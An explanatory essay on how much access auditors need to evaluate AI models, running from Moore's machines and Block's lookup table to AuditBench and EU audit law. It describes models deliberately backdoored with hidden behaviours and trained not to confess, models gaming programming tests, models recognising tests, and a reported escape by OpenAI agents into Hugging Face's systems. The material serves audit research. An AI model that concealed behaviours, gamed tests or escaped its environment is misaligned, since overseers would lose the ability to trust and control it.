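Edward F. Moore studied both gaps in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, which the experimenter cannot see. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output.

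Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. Suppose a machine has returned 0 a thousand times in a row. It may return 0 forever, or it may be counting its inputs and switch to 1 from the next one onwards. A longer experiment would rule out that machine, but not one that switches after the longer experiment ends.

A finite set of tests can determine all of a machine's later responses if its number of states is limited. If two machines with at most $n$ states each ever respond differently, they will do so on some sequence of at most $2n - 1$ inputs. For a machine with two possible inputs and at most three states, the responses to all 32 sequences of five inputs, each run from the same starting state, therefore determine every later response. This limit excludes a machine that counts to a thousand, which needs about a thousand states.

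Even then, the experimenter does not know how many states the machine has. A lamp that goes on and off with each press of a button may have two states, or four in a ring that run off, on, off, on. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two designs. Moore showed that when every state can be reached from every other, all machines with the same behaviour share a single smallest version. That version summarises the behaviour, but the real machine may have more states.

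### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used the difference between function and mechanism to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argued against a definition derived from the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. The definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.

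Block's counterexample is a machine that converses by lookup. The argument goes as follows:

1. A typed conversation of one hour can take only finitely many forms, because there are finitely many keys and a limit on typing speed.
2. Programmers with unlimited time could therefore write down a sensible reply to every possible sequence of remarks by the judge.
3. A machine that stored these replies and looked up the right one each time would have the capacity to reply sensibly throughout the hour.
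4. The machine would not be intelligent, because the only thinking behind its replies was done by the programmers.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

Block thinks some internal differences don't matter to whether something is intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but whose minds work very differently, and considers it chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

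One reply to Block is that the table could not physically exist. If the judge types 500 words and has only two sensible choices for each, the table needs replies for about $10^{150}$ sequences, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the definition was meant to say what intelligence is. His answer works as an objection to a definition of intelligence, but it gives an evaluator no reason to suspect that a real chatbot is a complete lookup table, and the size calculation is a good reason to rule that out.

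*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to a different part of the argument. It claims that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, makes it unintelligent. If so, the example fails to show that the processes matter. But even someone who rejects Block's conclusion about intelligence can accept that different processes could produce the same replies.

### Two ways to add on a clock

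Trained neural networks provide real examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means starting again from 0 after 58, much as 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so an evaluator could check every one. Zhong and colleagues found two main algorithms among networks that added with perfect accuracy.

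Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, as a clock hand does. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle contains it. This works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the logits are proportional to

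$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers when they are in their usual order. On a 12-hour clock, $w$ is 30°. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for both 6 + 7 and 10 + 3. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.966 for 6 + 7 but only 0.259 for 10 + 3, because the midpoint of 10 and 3 is much closer to the centre. For 1 + 7 the midpoint is exactly at the centre and all the answers tie. The trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, and because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite.

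Zhong and colleagues first told the networks apart by their gradients. The Clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication, so the two inputs generally have different effects on a logit. In the Pizza algorithm, the effects are the same. On a scale where 1 means identical gradients, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33. They also measured how much the correct answer's logit depended on the difference between the inputs. They divided the logit's average spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs, and got 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

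The gradient test needs white-box access, but the logit test uses only outputs. An evaluator with all 59 scores for each input could estimate the same ratio by subtracting the mean from each list of log-probabilities. With only labels, the evaluator would see 3,481 correct answers from each network. Scores can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that labels cannot. But the test is informative mainly because Zhong and colleagues had already worked out both algorithms. A low ratio alone would fit any mechanism whose outputs were less confident for some differences than others.

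Whether these count as two mechanisms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both networks fit a more abstract algorithm, which combines several partial clues that each narrow the sum to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers.

### Two networks that draw one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the first network's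 picture. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which changes all the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

The two networks' finished skull pictures are effectively identical. To see how each network produced its skull, Kumar and colleagues drew each neuron's activation as a separate image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the images were a patchwork that became symmetric only in the final layer.

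They then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which changes to illustrate but published the full set. They also tried changes in random directions across many weights, in case the trained network was orderly in some less obvious way, and got similar results. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

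Training also changes weights, so the difference might matter later. If a network draws the two halves of a face separately, what it learns about one half may not carry over to the other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same weakness and that it harms their handling of unusual inputs, their creativity and their ability to keep learning. The skull experiment did not test this hypothesis, because the researchers did not train either network on a new task afterwards.

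### What can narrow the candidates from outside

Errors are often better evidence of a model's method than correct answers. If a model answers 75 for 47 + 38 and 71 for 52 + 29, but gets 42 + 36 right, it is probably adding each column without carrying. Output scores may suggest the same procedure even when the model makes no mistake, for example if it correctly answers 85 for 47 + 38 but regularly gives 75 the second-highest score.

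Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three. They call this clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for the two sums, but one pair of prompts is not enough to support that claim. A single adding procedure would also fail if the model misread one of the numbers in the sentence about animals. Later models answer correctly, but as Kumar and colleagues note, this could be because they acquired one general procedure or only because they had more practice with such sums.

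Response times can distinguish a procedure that takes more steps on longer inputs from one that always takes the same number. Adding long numbers column by column takes more steps than adding short ones, but looking up a stored answer may not. Response times are less informative for a language model, because it takes roughly the same time to calculate each token however hard the question is. A long delay may be due to hidden reasoning or just a busy server.

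Limits on size can rule out whole classes of mechanism, as they did for Moore's counters and Block's table. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store only $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so if it multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly, it cannot have memorised all the products. It could still use any of several compact methods, or the service might be passing the question to a calculator.

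New inputs can help identify the mechanism if the candidates give different outputs for them. Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

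More data does not always expose such a shortcut. Oh and Jin imagine a world where sick and healthy patients are always positioned differently, and a network that detects illness from the positioning. The network would pass tests at every hospital. To expose the shortcut, an evaluator would have to construct the missing case, for example by editing signs of disease into the image of a patient positioned like a healthy one. But if two mechanisms give the same output for every possible input, no new input can distinguish them.

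A known architecture also favours some candidates over others. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, networks that made more use of *attention*, a component that can multiply its inputs, tended to learn the Clock algorithm, while those that relied more on their ReLU layers tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned to add used circles at all, so knowing the architecture would not have been enough to identify the algorithm. Oh and Jin point out that a constraint on structure applies only at its own level of detail. An evaluator who knows that a model first computes one quantity and then another still does not know how it computes each of them. Knowing the architecture helps most with the small ReLU networks whose weights outsiders can recover.

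### Whether mechanism matters if the behaviour is right

If the skull looks correct, it is fair to ask why anyone should care how the network draws it. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Block quotes a similar view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were.

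The objection can be right for the XOR box. A person who has checked all four inputs, will never send any others and will never modify the box has no practical need to know its mechanism.

Evaluators of large models can usually test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they need some reason to expect the model to handle the rest. A general mechanism would be one. A network with one procedure for addition will probably handle a new sum, but a network with many local rules may fail where none of them applies.

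Owners also change their models. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, so teaching it a better method in calculus would not improve its physics. Testing the model again after each change, as a defender of the objection might suggest, does not help anyone predict the effect of a change before making it.

Some questions are about the mechanism itself. Suppose a rule forbids lenders to infer an applicant's ethnicity and use it in a decision. Two models could make identical decisions about every applicant even though only one of them infers ethnicity and uses it. Only that model would break the rule, and comparing the models' decisions would not show which one it was.

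### Several explanations from the inside

Even white-box access may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that produce the behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

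Their other search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match had to hold even when the researchers replaced the neurons' values with values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest interpretations still left more than one.

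Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation that predicts or controls the network. Their uncertainty also differs from that of an outsider who sees only output scores. They knew every step of the calculation and could have found the effect of any damage by running the damaged network. They were unsure only which simplified account of those steps to give. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so they cannot be unique.

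Changing a model's internal parts can rule out some of the explanations that fit its outputs. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping only A reproduces every output, and so does keeping only B, so searching for the smallest sufficient circuit cannot show which is correct. But if A is set to zero in the full model while the input is 1, the output stays at 1 because B still works, whereas a model consisting of A alone would return 0. The same test on B rules out B alone, leaving the explanation that includes both. An evaluator with only output scores could not run either test, because both require access to the model's internal parts.

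Language models have similar backup routes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small models on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. Replacing the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. This count is based on logits, and Yavuz did not check whether the separate subsets also changed the text the models wrote.

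Researchers disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involved copying an earlier token. Searches with common and rare tokens produced different circuits, but these appeared to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the searches recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. The tasks or methods may explain the difference, so a researcher who finds one circuit cannot assume that another search would find an equivalent one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

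## Deciding when to ask for more than scores

Giving an evaluator access to a model's internals takes up the owner's staff time and creates some risk that trade secrets or the weights will leak. An evaluator who asks for this access should be able to name a conclusion that it would support and that scores would not. Researchers disagree about how often such a conclusion exists.

### Five objections and five replies

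Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries that return no scores are not enough for a rigorous audit, and most of these also apply to queries that return scores. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, answered each reason in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such guessing misses jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, her company uses all the historical data it can get, which show how the system treated real people. This is a good answer for a hiring or insurance model with years of recorded decisions. But a language model has no such records before its release, and afterwards they contain only the attacks people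 have already tried.

An evaluator also can't use queries to study a system's parts separately, such as a language model without the filter that checks its answers. O'Neil agrees but doesn't see this as a flaw, because an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, not where. If a healthcare algorithm treats black patients badly, the audit should report that and leave the cause to whoever repairs the algorithm. This argument fails when the claim is about one of the parts. If the model's weights may leak, for example, people need to know how it behaves without its filter, and tests of the filtered service don't show that.

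Casper and colleagues' third objection is that test results can mislead. A model can pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on exactly those cases. O'Neil accepts any reasoning as long as the model consistently passes a whole battery of tests. But a developer can still prepare for the battery, as did the hypothetical company behind the classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP. Historical records help because nobody can change how past applicants were treated, but only if the developer hands them over complete and unedited.

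The two sides mostly agree about explanations. Casper and colleagues say black-box explanation methods are often unreliable, and O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense and would rather test for harm. But an evaluator cannot always skip explanations, because in some places, including the EU, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to one.

Finally, black-box tests offer little help with repairing a model. A developer can train the model on the cases it got wrong, but this may not fix the underlying fault. O'Neil answers that repair is an engineer's job. An evaluator who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would profit from finding problems, or from finding only the ones they could fix.

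O'Neil's position is strongest where someone has recorded the harm, but much of the opposing case concerns harm that has not happened yet. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not remove the knowledge needed to answer them, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples restored such abilities. An evaluator who could only query the model would see refusals, while one who could fine-tune it could measure what someone who stole the weights could get it to do.

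### Why queries are the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that evaluators need to be able to query the finished model, because its training data, training procedure and architecture do not determine how it will behave. Evaluators can also query the model before release, test situations that have not yet arisen, and reuse the same tests after the developer changes the architecture.

An AI system's audit results may not match its behaviour in practice if the model recognises tests, or if the developer answers the evaluator's queries with a different model from the one in use. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are guaranteed to match is therefore too strong. They contrast AI systems with hiring departments, where people could misreport their preferences during an audit.

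An evaluator can decide when queries are not enough by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The evaluator starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong, so the choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a rule allows two groups' selection rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points. An evaluator submits 1,000 applications from each group, and the model selects 30% of one and 27% of the other. The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

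If the rule presumes that the model complies until someone shows that the gap is above 5 points, the model passes, because these data do not show that. If the rule presumes a violation until someone shows that the gap is below 5 points, the model fails, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 6.3 points. With 10,000 applications from each group and the same rates, the upper limit would be about 4 points, and the model would pass under both presumptions. The evaluator in this example needs more queries, and seeing the weights would hardly help.

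The presumption also changes how much evidence a developer will offer, because a company gains from handing it over only if it would otherwise fail by default.

### What more access added in experiments

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an investigator can find a fault without knowing what to look for. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

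The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with one extra tool, and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, or 896 in total.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain-text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
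| Chat and invented user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers begun by the investigator, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools, without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |

The best tool had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. A helper wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper, the agent did not use the completion tool at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so much of the gain probably came from the number and variety of the prompts.

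Five white-box tools read or altered the model's activations. Among models given the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

More access to a model can fail to help. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. A white-box tool that breaks activations into recognisable features raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools with helpers reached 15. With a model that wrote fake solutions to pass programming tests, the same white-box tool displayed features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and did not use this evidence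 to reach the right guess.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results therefore give little support to the idea that internal access reliably improves an audit. But they don't prove O'Neil right in general. All the black-box tools used text, not scores, so the benchmark did not test what scores would add. A more skilful investigator might have learned more from the activations. The researchers also planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. On the models trained on conversations and with the stronger method for preventing confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

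In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the number of queries and the depth of access, from answers to scores to successive hidden layers.

The number of queries mattered most for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Raising it from 4 to 100 reduced the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller networks, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits O'Neil's view, since the gap is a fact about the outputs.

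Access mattered more when the developer cheated. In this experiment, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer and still look plausible. Networks given only the answers did no better than chance at separating false responses from honest ones (AUC 0.50). Adding scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11. Casper and colleagues' third objection is right in this case, and scores solve only part of the problem.

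The remaining task was to detect lies by four open language models. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and layers further from the output added almost nothing. With that layer, 100 example replies gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without it. But the AUC of detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data. For one of these kinds, networks with log-probabilities did better than networks that also had activations, perhaps because the latter had learned details of the original lies from the activations.

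Human investigators have sometimes needed more than queries. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an ordinary interface did not. The exercise does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the successful team had both.

### Access without a copy of the weights

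An evaluator can analyze a model's internals without receiving a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe remote interfaces through which evaluators run their own analyses on the developer's servers, including analyses of activations and gradients. In one version, evaluators receive mock copies of the model and data, write and debug their tests on these, and then submit the tests to run on the real ones. The interface has to restrict what it returns, because a user could reconstruct the model from some combinations of weights and activations.

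Another option is a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each evaluator's job requires.

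Working on site does not guarantee useful access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Evaluations before a release can be just as short. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

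### Letting the developer do most of the work

Sometimes the evaluator has enough access but cannot afford enough tests, for example because an expert has to judge every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study protocols in which the developer does most of the testing and the evaluator does not have to trust the results. The simplest works by spot checks:

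1. The evaluator chooses a large random set of cases.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports whether each one passed or failed.
3. The evaluator checks that the reported results add up to the rate the developer claims.
4. The evaluator tests a small random selection again and rejects the claim if any result differs.

Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 2%, and the evaluator wants to catch a true rate of 3%. The test has 10,000 cases, of which 300 really fail. To support the claim, the developer can report at most 200 failures, so at least 100 of the results, or 1%, must be false. If the evaluator repeats and judges 300 randomly chosen cases instead of all 10,000, the chance of finding at least one false result is 95%.

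In general, to detect a gap of $g$, the developer tests about $1/g^2$ cases and the evaluator about $1/g$, up to constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such protocol can use substantially fewer. The saving is smaller with real data, because the evaluator still has to collect all $1/g^2$ cases, even though it doesn't have to judge them all. With artificial data from a public generator, both sides can produce the same cases from one random number, such as a lottery result drawn after the developer has fixed the model. Any number of evaluators can then check the same results, but what they learn applies to real users only if the artificial cases resemble real ones.

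Honest people may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A more elaborate protocol allows for this disagreement if the gap is more than twice the average, so an average disagreement of 1% requires a gap above 2 percentage points.

The proofs assume that the model does not change during the audit. They would not hold if the developer could swap it after seeing the cases, so the evaluator also needs a way to confirm that all the answers come from the same model. The protocols verify averages, such as accuracy, calibration or the rate of harmful answers. They cannot show that no harmful answer exists or how the model produced its answers.

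### What the law gives evaluators

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate Union-wide risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when the information already gathered is not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access.

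The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026). A request must specify the technical means of access and a deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. Access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The article on access does not mention log-probabilities, but anyone with the weights can compute them. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluation, so that the provider cannot study the test queries.

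These rights belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Outside researchers gain no right to query a model or see its weights.

For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, internal access is a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, an organisation that certifies such systems must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may see the trained model and its parameters only where this is necessary, on a reasoned request, and after every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. *Article 74* puts similar conditions on the authorities that supervise the market. They may see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system conforms and if tests based on the provider's data and documentation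 have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. An evaluator working under these rules should therefore record what each earlier test left undecided, in order to justify any request for more access.

Voluntary standards are vaguer. Charnock and colleagues quote one, AEF-1, that calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics under test. They define three levels of access themselves, and suggest that plain queries might be enough for a minor update, log-probabilities for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result.

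New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur explain, evaluators must use historical data unless there is too little of it, in which case they may use test data. The rules also require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption to test. A test can reject a presumption with statistical significance but cannot confirm one. If the requirement means that the test must reject the presumption, no amount of data will meet it when evaluators presume that a tool is fair and it is.

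California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that its definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Where no law applies, the developer decides what to disclose, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says third-party evaluators are usually in this position.

### Matching access to the claim

To choose a level of access, an evaluator can imagine two models, one for which the claim being tested is true and one for which it is false. If the models' labels would differ often enough to notice, label-only access is enough. If the labels would usually agree but the scores would differ, the evaluator needs scores. If two such models could return the same scores for every input, more queries won't help, and the evaluator needs access to something other than scores.

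The table applies this to kinds of claims an evaluator might want to make. The middle column gives the least access that could support each claim, and the last column gives what else the evaluator needs.

| Claim | Least access | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| This input makes the model fail | Label-only | The input and one query to confirm it |
| The model selects one group too rarely | Label-only | Enough applications that resemble real ones |
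| The model fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs of this kind | Label-only | 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and a model that does not recognise tests |
| The developer's published failure rate is right | Label-only | The developer's result for every case, random rechecks and a fixed model |
| The model would write this exact text once in a million responses | Scores | An interface that scores text supplied by the evaluator |
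| A slight change in this feature moves the score | Scores | Precise scores that nobody has altered |
| The classifier withstands the known attacks of someone who has its weights | White-box | Several kinds of attack, including some that do not use gradients |
| No change within this budget causes an error | White-box | A mathematical proof, since failed attacks are not enough |
| A thief could not easily restore a dangerous ability | White-box, with fine-tuning | A serious attempt to restore it |
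| The model infers ethnicity and uses it in decisions | White-box | A test that alters the inferred value inside the model and watches the decision |
| The developer knew about the fault before release | Documents | Internal test results with dates |

More access can be more practical even when less would be enough in principle. Repeated sampling could replace the score of the one-in-a-million text, but only with an enormous number of responses. A white-box attack may find in minutes an error that a label-only attack would need millions of queries to find. An evaluator can therefore argue to a developer that more access would save time and queries, without claiming that queries alone could never be enough.

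Some claims take more access to check because the developer has a reason to cheat. For example, labels alone are enough to measure a hiring model's selection rates if they come from the model that employers use. An evaluator who doubts that they do should ask for logs of real decisions or access to the servers before asking for activations, because the doubt is about which model produced the labels.

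When a developer refuses the access needed to support a claim, the evaluator can still publish a narrower claim. Instead of "the classifier is robust", the evaluator might write "the Square Attack, with this budget and 10,000 queries per image, failed on 91% of the images". Casper and colleagues ask evaluators to state their access and methods in every audit, and a claim worded this way includes both.
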